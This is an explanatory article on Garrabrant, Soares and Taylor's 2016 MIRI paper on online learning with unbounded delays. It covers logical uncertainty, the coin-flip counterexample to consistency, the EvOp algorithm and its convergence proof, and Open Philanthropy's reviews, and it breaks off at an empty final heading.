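# Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016)

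## Predicting computations that are too large to run

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is a 2016 paper on machine learning theory by Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical research meant to reduce the risks from advanced AI. They posted the first version to the preprint server arXiv on 18 April 2016 and the fourth on 7 September. They studied a predictor that learns from the answers to its earlier predictions when those answers arrive later and later. They showed that no method can then guarantee that its average loss will catch up with that of the best forecaster available to it. They also gave an algorithm, EvOp, that still converges to the best possible predictions on any subsequence of questions where one of its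 forecasters makes those predictions and the answers eventually arrive.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had this paper reviewed in 2016 while deciding whether to fund MIRI, whose work it found hard to judge. It asked for the results that MIRI thought most noteworthy from the previous 18 months and received five. Four of its technical advisers took part in the review (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), along with seven computer science professors and one graduate student from outside. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes two external reviews and one internal review of this paper. MIRI's executive director replied point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He included a forecast he had made beforehand, which gave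 a 57% chance that an outside reviewer would find this paper "meh", 35% "bad" and 8% "good". MIRI (2016) later described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI 500,000 dollars for the year, about a third of the annual sum it would have given to help MIRI grow as fast as possible.

### Logical uncertainty

A person can know exactly which program a computer is running and still not know what it will print. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a person already knows but that the person has not had the time or computing power to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which grew out of this paper, contrasts it with ordinary uncertainty. If the program's output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, a person can work it out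 by thinking for long enough, but no amount of thinking will reveal an output that depends on a coin toss nobody in the room saw.

In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, the MIRI post that announced the paper, Soares gave a practical example. He imagined someone choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a particular dataset. Quicksort is usually faster. Running both would show which is faster on this dataset, but that would defeat the purpose of choosing. The person has plenty of relevant knowledge and wants to use it to estimate the probability that quicksort will be faster.

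Standard probability theory doesn't help here because it doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a computation. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose B is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and that B is true. Then B is provable in arithmetic, and a provable claim follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so B must have probability 0.

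*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper from the same month, states the difficulty in general form. It calls an assignment of probabilities to logical sentences *coherent* if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up. A theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove the output of any program that halts, because a step-by-step record of the run is a proof. A coherent assignment must therefore give probability 1 to the true output of every halting program, so it describes the beliefs of someone who has had an infinite time to think.

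Soares overstated this in the announcement by attributing the 0 or 1 to the axioms of probability. An internal reviewer of the companion paper pointed out that, strictly, coherence forces it. Soares conceded the point, though it makes little practical difference. One can always define a distribution in which variables named "φ" and "not φ" vary independently, but it is useless for reasoning about φ because the names are only labels.

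The coherence requirement therefore has to be relaxed, but requiring coherence only in the limit is too weak. An algorithm could meet that requirement by assigning arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof, then switching to 1 or 0. It would give no sensible predictions about computations too large to run. We still need an account of which probabilities are reasonable *before* the algorithm finds a proof.

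### Digits of pi and halting machines

In his announcement, Soares names two things that a reasonable predictor should pick up. The first is logical relations between claims, which the companion paper covers. If two claims exclude each other, their probabilities should sum to at most 1 even while both are undecided. The second is frequency, which Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor address. If nine out of ten similar claims have turned out true, and nothing else bears on the next one, it should get a probability of about 90%.

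The paper's example is an infinite string of bits. The *n*th bit is 1 if the 10^*n*-th decimal digit of pi is a 7, and 0 otherwise. The early bits are easy to compute, but the hundredth depends on digit 10^100, which nobody will reach by computing the digits in order. A good predictor that has seen 7s appear about a tenth of the time should give each late bit about a 10% probability of being 1, unless it finds a quick way to calculate the digit. It should do this even without a proof that the digits of pi are evenly distributed.

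The authors then interleave this string with another, whose bits say which Turing machines (idealized computer programs) halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every machine, so no computable predictor can get all the halting bits right. Feedback is also one-sided, since running a machine can confirm that it halts but never that it will run forever. The pi bits are no harder to predict than before, so a good predictor should keep giving them a probability of 10%, whatever it does with the halting bits. A single score for the whole string would hide that success, so the authors want guarantees that hold on subsequences.

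### The model

In online learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner makes predictions one after another and finds out the outcomes as it goes. It usually starts with a collection of forecasters, often called experts. A forecaster is any rule that turns the observations so far into a prediction, such as "always say 10%". The learner must work out which forecasters to follow. In the standard setting, each outcome arrives right after the prediction. In this paper, it arrives after a delay, which represents the time it takes to run the computation. The delays are unbounded, meaning that no fixed limit holds for all predictions.

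In the paper's version, an environment produces an infinite sequence of outcomes $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and a sequence of observations $o_1, o_2, \ldots$. Each observation reveals finitely many outcomes. One might contain "$x_3$ is 1 and $x_7$ is 0", and the next might be empty. Observations are always accurate, but they can reveal outcomes in any order, and some outcomes are never revealed. At step $n$, a forecaster has only the first $n-1$ observations, and it either outputs a prediction $y_n$ of $x_n$ or abstains. A forecaster that is good only at digits of pi can therefore predict the pi bits and skip the rest, and one can judge it on the subsequence of steps at which it predicts. There may be infinitely many forecasters, as long as one can number them $f_1, f_2, \ldots$.

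A loss function $L(x, y)$ measures how bad the prediction $y$ was once the outcome is $x$. Squared error, $(x-y)^2$, is the standard case. The authors put two conditions on the loss:

- It must be *strongly convex* in the prediction, which means that its graph is bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature $\rho$ everywhere. There is then a single best prediction at each step, and missing it by a distance $d$ costs at least $\frac{\rho}{2}d^2$ extra on average.
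- It must be *Lipschitz*, which means that moving the prediction by $d$ changes the loss by at most $\kappa d$, for some constant $\kappa$. This limits how much damage one surprising outcome can do.

Squared error on predictions between 0 and 1 meets both conditions, with $\rho = \kappa = 2$. The logarithmic score fails the Lipschitz condition because its penalty grows without limit as a predictor nears certainty in the wrong answer. If a bit is 1 with probability 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of 0 and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The true probability gives the lowest expected squared error, so low loss is a reasonable sign of good probabilities.

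The usual way to judge a learner is by its regret, its total loss minus the total loss of whichever forecaster did best in hindsight. If $F$ is the collection of forecasters and $y_i^f$ is the prediction that $f$ makes of $x_i$, then after $n$ predictions

$$R_n(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i^f) \;-\; \min_{g \in F} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i^g).$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the average regret. A learner is *consistent* if its expected average regret goes to zero:

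$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_n(f)]}{n} = 0.$$

Consistency in this sense is unrelated to logical consistency. In the 10% example, a forecaster that always predicts 50% has a regret of about 0.16 per bit relative to one that always predicts 10%. This regret per bit never shrinks, so the forecaster is not consistent. Standard online learning algorithms are consistent when outcomes arrive promptly, but no algorithm is consistent in general when delays grow quickly enough.

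That formula contains an expectation because the outcomes and observations in the model come from a probability distribution, although the digits of pi are not random. A random environment makes the "correct" probabilities well defined. If a biased coin produces the bits, 10% is the right answer by construction, and one can try to prove that a learner converges to it. For pi itself, the true probability of each bit is 0 or 1. Explaining why 10% is still the right answer requires a definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to a predictor with limited computing power. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor knew of no satisfactory definition, so they used the random setting as a simplified substitute.

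One external reviewer doubted that the model captures the problem it is meant for. The reviewer asked why delays should matter in the long run if all the computations are of one type, since enough answers will eventually come in. If there are several types, the reviewer argued, the learner should get some context telling it which type it faces, because otherwise it can use only the order of events.

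Soares answered by describing the intended use. Levin search runs all the numbered programs of a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) in parallel, dividing the running time among them. The learner sees each result when its program halts, for example that program 37 halted at time 10^19 with output 1, and tries to predict the outputs of programs that halt late. In the model's terms, the outcomes are the programs' outputs, each observation lists the programs that have just halted, and the outcome of a program that never halts is never revealed. The learner therefore gets every type of computation at once and has to find the predictable ones. Soares called this a "weird setup" and agreed that prediction in it is very difficult, which is how he explained the strong assumptions in the paper's main theorem.

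The learner has context for its predictions because it sees each machine's number. The number determines the program, so a forecaster can in principle tell what kind of computation it is predicting. The paper's counterexample to consistency shows why delays matter.

### Why MIRI studied the problem

MIRI's interest came from its research agenda on AI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every part of the machine and still be unable to tell which chute the ball will come out of, because tracing the mechanism is too much work. Soares and Fallenstein argue that almost all the reasoning of a smarter-than-human system would be like this. When it considers the consequences of a plan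 or the effects of running some software, it estimates something it could in principle deduce. Anyone who wants such a system to be highly reliable therefore needs to know what reliable reasoning of this kind is. They compare the problem to chess, where nobody can build the full tree of possible games, but it would be hard to justify trusting a program's shortcuts without the idea of the tree.

The internal reviewer of the 2016 paper found logical uncertainty interesting but was "not personally convinced that logical uncertainty is inordinately safety-relevant". The reviewer did think that methods with a better theoretical basis are probably safer, and that this alone is a fairly good reason to work on something. The reviewer guessed that MIRI might also expect self-modifying AI systems to eventually rebuild themselves to fit a good theory of bounded reasoning, and so think it better to start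 with that theory, but did not find this argument persuasive. Another motive the reviewer suggested was a link to counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would happen if one acted differently. The reviewer thought that progress on counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty, but not the other way round.

Soares replied that the reviewer's exception was his main reason. He thought strong safety guarantees would be nearly impossible without a solid understanding of how an AI system does its abstract reasoning, and he found this part of the problem surprisingly tractable. He considered the self-modification story plausible but gave it low priority. He worried more that an advanced system would be under pressure to correct its own irrationalities, so a safety measure that relied on one of them might not last.

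He disagreed outright about counterfactuals. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When two copies of the same deterministic program play a single round, it seems right for one copy to reason that if it cooperates, so will the other. This requires it to assign probabilities to both "this program outputs *cooperate*" and "this program outputs *defect*", one of which is logically impossible. In his view, then, logical uncertainty comes before counterfactuals.

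MIRI and the reviewers disagree about more than this paper. Replying to a review of a different MIRI paper, Soares guessed that two disagreements explained most of the gap between MIRI's priorities and those of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more likely that basic research could influence what kind of advanced AI comes first. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial. They agreed most strongly that this work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came within 20 years and through deep learning.

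## Why total and average regret fail when delays grow

Average regret measures skill only if luck evens out over many predictions. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor describe an environment, $P^{\#}$, where it never does. A forecaster must predict one fair coin flip once, a second flip ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. All $10^{k-1}$ predictions of the $k$th flip have the same answer, and the forecaster must make them all before seeing how the coin landed.

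The paper's formula for the observations doesn't quite match this description. It counts the finished coins correctly but uses that count as the number of outcomes revealed, so after three coins it would reveal only three of the 111 outcomes. The argument works either way, because a forecaster never learns anything about the coin it is currently predicting.

### Gamblers on a run of coins

Suppose the learner has three forecasters. One of them, $f^*$, always assigns heads a probability of 0.5. The other two are gamblers, with $f^1$ always assigning heads a probability of 1 and $f^0$ always assigning it 0. Since nothing is known about the current coin, 0.5 is the best possible prediction, and $f^*$ is Bayes-optimal (each of its predictions has the lowest expected loss given the observations so far, and the outcome of each is eventually observed). Under squared error, $f^*$ loses 1/4 on every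 prediction, while a gambler loses either 0 or 1.

The table follows one possible run of six coins.

| Coin | Result | Predictions so far | Loss of $f^*$ | Loss of $f^1$ | Loss of $f^0$ | Regret of $f^*$ per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | tails | 11 | 2.75 | 10 | 1 | 16% |
| 3 | heads | 111 | 27.75 | 10 | 101 | 16% |
| 4 | heads | 1,111 | 278 | 10 | 1,101 | 24% |
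| 5 | tails | 11,111 | 2,778 | 10,010 | 1,101 | 15% |
| 6 | heads | 111,111 | 27,778 | 10,010 | 101,101 | 16% |

The best forecaster, $f^*$, always trails one of the gamblers, because the latest coin accounts for at least nine tenths of the predictions so far and one gambler has just guessed it right. After six coins, $f^*$ has lost 27,778, however they land. The gambler who was right about the sixth coin lost nothing on its 100,000 predictions, so that gambler's total loss is at most 11,111. The regret of $f^*$ is therefore at least 16,667, which is 15% of the number of predictions. It is also at least 15% after sixty coins or six hundred.

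A bad record doesn't keep a gambler behind for long, either. After the fifth coin, $f^1$ had lost 10,010 out of a possible 11,111, but one lucky guess put it back in front.

No other forecaster can escape this. If a forecaster gives heads a probability of $p$ and the coin is fair, its expected loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^2 + \tfrac12 p^2 = \tfrac14 + \left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

which is never below 1/4. So after $n$ predictions, at the end of any coin, every forecaster has an expected total loss of at least $n/4$. The luckier gambler has lost at most $n/10$, whatever happened. The expected average regret is then at least 0.15 at the end of every coin, and it cannot go to zero, which is what consistency requires. For $f^*$ it is actually about 0.20. The gambler that got the last coin right was, on average, right about half of the earlier predictions too, so it typically loses about $n/20$.

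Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor argue slightly differently. To avoid high regret against both gamblers, a forecaster would have to lean towards the true result of every coin, and with fair coins it is certain to fail infinitely often. They say each failure leads to regret of at least 15% of all possible loss. That figure is slightly too high for a forecaster that happened to be exactly right about all the earlier coins, whose regret could be as low as 12.5%, but the average over all runs is still at least 15%.

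The first external reviewer for Open Philanthropy called the impossibility result trivial, while noting that nobody had published it. In the reviewer's version, the $n$th answer is delayed by about $e^n$ steps, so by time $T$ the learner has seen only about $\log T$ answers and can't tell which forecaster to follow. But long delays alone don't prevent learning, because if the outcomes were independent draws from one distribution, even $\log T$ answers would eventually identify the best of a finite set of forecasters. The internal reviewer tried to build a counterexample from independent rounds and found that average regret still went to zero, though only at the rate $1/\log T$.

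Total and average regret fail in $P^{\#}$ because the outcomes are both delayed and correlated. If the environment had flipped 100,000 separate coins in its sixth stage, $f^1$ would have had a loss of about 50,000 on them, give or take a few hundred, and $f^*$ would have easily done better. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor expect similar correlations when a learner predicts real computations, such as a physics simulation in which larger environments contain many copies of a chaotic subsystem that all behave alike. A forecaster that makes extreme predictions about that subsystem is in the same position as $f^1$.

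### The dispute over expected regret

The second external reviewer did not accept the argument. The reviewer wrote that regret in a random environment is defined with expected losses, so $f^*$ should have vanishing regret in expectation even if its regret in any actual run is large.

Whether this is right depends on whether we take the expectation or the worst case over rivals first. One definition, often called pseudo-regret, takes the expectation first. It finds how far $f^*$ is expected to trail each rival, then takes the largest of these values. After six coins, each gambler has an expected loss of 55,556, twice that of $f^*$. No rival is expected to beat $f^*$, so its pseudo-regret is exactly zero. The other definition compares $f^*$ with whichever rival did best in each run, then averages over runs, and in every run one of the gamblers beats $f^*$.

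The impossibility result holds under the paper's definition, which takes the maximum over rivals inside the expectation. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, define regret and consistency in the same way. The reviewer's point still matters, because under the other definition $f^*$ is consistent and the impossibility disappears. Soares wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of the review and did not respond to this point.

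The practical difficulty remains under either definition. A learner isn't told that the coins are fair, so it can't calculate any forecaster's expected loss. It has data from only one run, so it can add up only the losses that occurred. At the end of each coin, a gambler has the lowest total by a wide margin. Comparing totals therefore won't identify a consistent forecaster, even if the collection contains one.

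### Exponential weights and decaying weights

The first reviewer asked why the authors had ignored "the simplest algorithm of all", the exponentially weighted average forecaster. It gives each forecaster a weight of $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is that forecaster's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a small positive number called the learning rate, and predicts the weighted average of their forecasts. A forecaster whose total loss grows faster than the others' soon loses its influence. The reviewer suggested running this algorithm on whatever answers had arrived and said that the paper should explain why if it didn't work.

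Soares replied that $P^{\#}$ was designed to show why. After each coin, the method becomes almost certain that the next will land the same way. In the run above, $f^1$ leads $f^*$ by 17,768 after six coins, so with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, $f^*$ has about $10^{-77}$ times the weight of $f^1$. The method then predicts heads a million times for the seventh coin, with a 50% chance that every prediction is wrong. Its expected loss on that coin is 500,000, compared with 250,000 for $f^*$. It therefore fails under both the reviewers' preferred definition of regret and the paper's, and does worse than a learner that ignores all the data. Shrinking $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the usual tuning, doesn't help because the gambler's lead grows in proportion to $n$.

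This is a good answer, and including it in the paper would have helped. The paper says only that a predictor that weights forecasters by regret will have trouble singling out $f^*$.

The paper does consider an obvious repair, which is to let later predictions count for less. Suppose the loss on the $n$th prediction gets a weight of $1/(10n)$. The number of predictions grows about tenfold with each coin, and the weights over any tenfold stretch add up to about $\frac{1}{10}\ln 10 \approx 0.23$. Every coin now counts about equally, however many times the forecasters had to predict it. Over 100 coins, $f^*$ has a weighted loss of about 5.8. A gambler has about 11.5, with a typical deviation of 1.2. Luck evens out, and exponential weighting on these losses would find $f^*$. (It would take a while, since 100 coins require about $10^{99}$ predictions.)

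Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor then change the environment so that the $k$th coin repeats $10^{10^k}$ times. The weights up to the end of that coin sum to about $0.23 \times 10^k$, and the last coin again has nine tenths of the total. Under these weights, the new environment behaves like $P^{\#}$, so the same problem with gamblers returns.

A weighting of roughly $1/(n \ln n)$ would handle this faster environment but fail in a still faster one. If the weights add up to infinity, an environment can always repeat each coin so often that it outweighs everything before it. If they add up to a finite number, the early coins can permanently determine the ranking. One could fit the weights to each environment, but Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor call this "tantamount to hardcoding the optimal forecaster in from the beginning".

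### What other work on delayed feedback shows

The paper's introduction states that earlier research on delayed feedback, including that of Joulani and colleagues, assumed bounded delays. The first reviewer pointed out that this was wrong. The main theorem of Joulani and colleagues allows unbounded delays, as does that of *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* (Quanrud and Khashabi, 2015), which the reviewed version did not cite. The fourth version cites it but still describes the framework of Joulani and colleagues as limited to bounded delays. The question is whether these results are useful for analysing $P^{\#}$.

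Joulani and colleagues run a pool of copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Each copy makes one prediction and waits for the answer before making another. (EvOp later applies the same rule to comparisons between forecasters.) If all the copies are waiting, the method creates a new one. Each copy always has its last answer before it predicts again, so the standard guarantee for learning without delays applies to it. If at most $G$ answers are outstanding at any time, the pool never needs more than $G+1$ copies. When the base algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{n}$, the pool has regret of order $\sqrt{(G+1)n}$. With a fixed delay of 99 steps and a million predictions, the regret is about 10,000, or 1% of the number of predictions, up to a constant factor.

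On $P^{\#}$, the sixth coin requires 100,000 copies, of which 90,000 are new and untrained. The bound is about 105,000 out of 111,111 predictions, so it rules out almost nothing.

Quanrud and Khashabi studied online gradient descent, which adjusts its prediction slightly whenever an answer arrives. They proved that its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays, however long each delay is. $D$ equals the number of outstanding answers at each step, added up over all steps. For six coins, $D$ is about 5.05 billion, and its square root is about 71,000, or 64% of the number of predictions. This percentage stays about the same in longer runs, because on $P^{\#}$ the total delay is about $0.41n^2$, where $n$ is the number of predictions. The bound guarantees vanishing average regret only when $D$ grows more slowly than $n^2$, so it gives no such guarantee on $P^{\#}$.

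The reviewer gave a simpler condition under which average regret vanishes, which is that the delays up to time $t$ grow more slowly than $t$. $P^{\#}$ narrowly fails this condition too, since the first prediction of each coin waits about nine times as long as the sequence has already run. The impossibility result therefore still stands, but the correction narrows its scope, because standard methods work even with unbounded delays if the delays grow slowly enough. Delays grow too fast in MIRI's intended application, where computations take exponentially longer to run, so nearly every answer is outstanding at any moment and total delay is about $n^2/2$.

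Newer results don't change this. Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, describe $\sqrt{n+D}$ as the minimax rate, meaning the best that any method can guarantee in the worst case. For strongly convex losses such as squared error, which allow faster learning, the best bound that Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026) list in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* is of order $\log n$ plus the smaller of $G\log n$ and $\sqrt{D}$. After six coins, $G\log n$ is over a million, so $\sqrt{D}$ is the smaller term and the bound is no better than before. No future bound could make average regret vanish on $P^{\#}$, because the actual average regret there is at least 15%.

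The idea behind $P^{\#}$ also predates the paper. Joulani and colleagues describe how to show that a fixed delay of $d$ steps must increase regret, using a sequence that stays constant within each block of $d+1$ steps. Over $n$ steps, the learner gets $n/(d+1)$ separate chances to learn, each with $d+1$ times as much at stake, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{(d+1)n}$. Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, give this as the optimal rate for a constant delay. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor make each block ten times as long as the last, so one block always dominates and more data doesn't effectively give the learner more chances.

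Reweighting has since proved useful elsewhere. In *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays*, Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied players who learn a game by playing it repeatedly and see only the losses from their own moves, after a delay. Once delays grow like $t \log t$, they note, every algorithm's regret can become proportional to the number of rounds. They proved that a weighted version of regret can still vanish at such delays, and that the players' weighted average behavior then approaches an equilibrium of the game. Those delays are only slightly longer than those in $P^{\#}$. In the faster-growing variant, by contrast, the answer to the first prediction of a new coin, made at step $n$, arrives about $n^{10}$ steps later.

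## How EvOp finds the best forecaster

The gamblers in the coin environment do well because one lucky guess can make 100,000 of their predictions correct. EvOp removes this advantage by counting only one of those predictions. When it compares two forecasters, it picks a prediction they disagree on and waits for the answer before picking another.

### The guarantee

A *Bayes-optimal* forecaster such as $f^*$ predicts only when the answer will arrive with probability 1, and each prediction minimizes expected loss: $y_n = \arg\min_y \mathbb{E}[L(x_n, y) \mid o_1, \ldots, o_{n-1}]$. It doesn't have to predict at every step. For example, if the digits of pi are modeled as flips of a biased coin, a forecaster that gives those bits 10% and skips the halting bits is Bayes-optimal. Two Bayes-optimal forecasters agree wherever both predict, because each step has only one best prediction.

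A subsequence of predictions is *independent* if a forecaster learns the outcome of each prediction before making the next one in the subsequence. The outcomes may still be statistically related.

A learner is *eventually optimal* if it does as well, in the limit, as any Bayes-optimal forecaster in its collection. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that EvOp has this property (their Theorem 1). If $f^s$ is Bayes-optimal and predicts on a subsequence $s$, then with probability 1

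$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \left| L(x_{s_n}, y^{\text{EvOp}}_{s_n}) - L(x_{s_n}, y^{f^s}_{s_n}) \right| = 0.$$

This guarantee is about single predictions, whereas consistency is about averages. Open Philanthropy's internal reviewer at first couldn't see how it could be true, since the outcomes are random, but then guessed the reason, which is that EvOp's predictions converge to those of $f^s$. By the Lipschitz condition, the difference between their losses then goes to zero whatever the outcomes are. The guarantee covers all predictable subsequences at once, and EvOp doesn't need to be told which ones they are.

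### How EvOp scores a forecaster

EvOp works from a numbered list of forecasters, $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, which may be infinite. Its first routine, `testseq`, takes two forecasters $f_i$ and $f_j$ and a whole number $m$. It goes through the steps in order until it finds one where both forecasters make predictions that differ by more than $1/m$, and uses that step as a test. It skips all further disagreements until the answer to that test arrives, then looks for the next test.

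(The pseudocode that Garrabrant and colleagues printed differs from this in two ways, both evidently slips. It records the step at which the answer arrived instead of the step of the prediction, and it lets a new disagreement replace the one it is waiting on. With a fixed delay of two steps and constant disagreement, it would never complete a test.)

The second routine, `relscore`, adds up the results of the tests $s_1, s_2, \ldots$:

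$$\text{relscore}(i,j,m) = \sum_{k} \left( L(x_{s_k}, y^i_{s_k}) - L(x_{s_k}, y^j_{s_k}) - \frac{\rho\varepsilon}{2m^2} \right).$$

A low score is good for $f_i$. The last term lowers the score slightly. In that term, $\rho$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $\varepsilon$ is any number between 0 and 1.

The threshold $1/m$ keeps the allowance from protecting bad forecasters. If $f_j$ is Bayes-optimal and $f_i$ differs from it by $d$, then the expected loss of $f_i$ is at least $\frac{\rho}{2}d^2$ higher. Every test has $d > 1/m$, so the expected difference is more than $\rho/2m^2$. The allowance is only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that, so the score of $f_i$ still rises on average. The allowance makes a rival's luck count for less over time, because after more tests the rival needs a larger lead to raise the score of $f_i$ by the same amount.

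Finally, `maxscore` finds the worst result for $f_i$ over all rivals and thresholds:

$$\text{maxscore}(i) = \max_{j \ge 1,\; m \ge 0} \; \big( i - j - m + \text{relscore}(i,j,m) \big).$$

EvOp copies the prediction of the forecaster with the lowest `maxscore` among those that don't abstain. EvOp doesn't have to be given the right forecaster to compare the others against. If a Bayes-optimal forecaster is on the list, a bad forecaster will eventually score badly against it, and that one comparison is enough to rule the bad forecaster out.

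The terms $i$, $j$ and $m$ let EvOp handle an infinite list of forecasters. At $m = 0$, the threshold $1/m$ counts as infinite, so there are no tests and `relscore` is zero. Comparing $f_i$ with $f_1$ at that threshold shows that the `maxscore` of $f_i$ is always at least $i - 1$, so EvOp can stop after considering finitely many candidates. The $-j$ and $-m$ terms keep good forecasters from being rejected because a rival got lucky. Among infinitely many rivals, some could beat even the best forecaster by a wide margin, so a rival far down the list needs a bigger lead to count. A rival also needs a bigger lead when $m$ is large, because the tests then include tiny disagreements.

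### A run on the coins

Suppose EvOp uses squared error ($\rho = 2$) and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and its list consists of, in order, the always-heads gambler $f^1$, the always-tails gambler $f^0$ and the optimal forecaster $f^*$. The predictions of $f^*$ differ from each gambler's by exactly 0.5. The difference must be more than $1/m$, so the first threshold at which EvOp can compare $f^*$ with either gambler is $m = 3$, where the allowance is $1/18$, or about 0.056.

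Each coin now provides one test, however many times the forecasters predict it. When $f^1$ is tested against $f^*$, tails adds $1 - 0.25 - 0.056 = 0.694$ to the score of $f^1$ and heads subtracts 0.306. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the score rises by about 0.194 per coin. It starts at $1 - 3 - 3 = -5$. Because $f^*$ is third on the list, it has a `maxscore` of 2, so the score of $f^1$ has to rise by 7 points before EvOp prefers $f^*$, which takes 36 coins.

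| Coins (half heads) | maxscore of $f^1$ | maxscore of $f^0$ | maxscore of $f^*$ | EvOp copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $f^1$ |
| 24 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $f^1$ |
| 30 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 2 | $f^1$ |
| 36 | 2 | 3 | 2 | tie |
| 40 | 2.78 | 3.78 | 2 | $f^*$ |
| 48 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 | $f^*$ |

(In the last row, $m = 4$ gives the gamblers a slightly worse score than $m = 3$.)

Thirty-six coins require about $10^{35}$ predictions. The exact number of coins depends on luck, since over 36 coins the score of $f^1$ typically strays from its expected value by about 3 points, which is as much as the score is expected to change over 15 coins. Until the switch, EvOp predicts heads every time, and its expected loss is twice that of $f^*$. If $f^*$ had been first on the list, EvOp would have copied it from the start, barring a long streak of heads or tails. EvOp eventually settles on $f^*$ whatever the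 order of the list, while exponential weighting never does in this example.

### Why it converges

The proof has two main parts. The first (Lemma 1) shows that if $f_z$ is a Bayes-optimal forecaster that makes infinitely many predictions, its `maxscore` stays below some finite bound. This requires the waiting rule, which ensures that the results of all earlier tests are available when $f_z$ makes a test prediction. Its prediction is then the best possible given those results, so its rival is expected to do worse than $f_z$ on the next test, whatever the earlier results were.

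To make this precise, Garrabrant and colleagues use strong convexity to split each result into luck and a penalty. If the rival $f_j$ differs from $f_z$ by $d$ on a test, then

$$L(x, y^z) - L(x, y^j) \le r - v, \qquad v = \tfrac{\rho}{2} d^2.$$

Here $r$ is the luck. It is zero on average and never larger than $\kappa d$, where $\kappa$ is the Lipschitz constant. The rival gains $r$ and pays $v$. A variant of Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a series of fair bets can stray from zero, then gives

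$$P\left(\sum_{k=1}^{t} (r_k - v_k) \ge \lambda\right) \le e^{-b\lambda}, \qquad b = \rho/\kappa^2.$$

For squared error, $b$ is 1/2, so after any given number of tests, a rival has at most a 0.7% chance of being 10 points ahead.

The proof needs a bound that holds for every number of tests, every rival and every threshold together. The allowance makes the probabilities shrink geometrically as the number of tests grows, and the $-j$ and $-m$ terms make them shrink geometrically across rivals and thresholds, so their sum is finite and goes to zero as $\lambda$ grows. One step in the published calculation is wrong, because it sets $m = 1$ in a denominator where larger values of $m$ make the bound worse. The lemma still holds, because Ville's inequality, a standard result about sums of this kind, shows that the chance of a rival *ever* being $\lambda$ ahead is at most $e^{-b\lambda}$, even without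 the allowance.

The second part (Lemma 2) concerns any forecaster that keeps disagreeing with $f_z$ by at least a fixed amount $\delta$. The proof uses an $m$ with $1/m < \delta$. Every prediction of $f_z$ gets an answer, so no test waits forever for its result, and there are infinitely many tests. The bad forecaster's expected score rises with each test, and the same inequality shows that chance can't keep its actual score low forever, so its `maxscore` goes to infinity.

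The `maxscore` of the $i$th forecaster is at least $i - 1$, so only finitely many forecasters can ever score below the bound for $f_z$. EvOp eventually stops choosing those that keep disagreeing with $f_z` by a fixed amount. Others may predict at the same steps as $f_z$ only finitely often, so EvOp eventually stops choosing them at steps where $f_z$ predicts. The rest converge to $f_z$ wherever both predict. Since only finitely many forecasters remain, EvOp's predictions also converge to those of $f_z$, which proves the theorem.

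This argument relies on the requirement that every answer arrives. If two forecasters disagree about a program that never halts, EvOp waits forever for the answer, and that comparison makes no further progress at that threshold. This can't happen in a comparison with $f_z$, because a test requires both forecasters to predict, and $f_z$ predicts only outcomes that are eventually revealed.

### How long it takes

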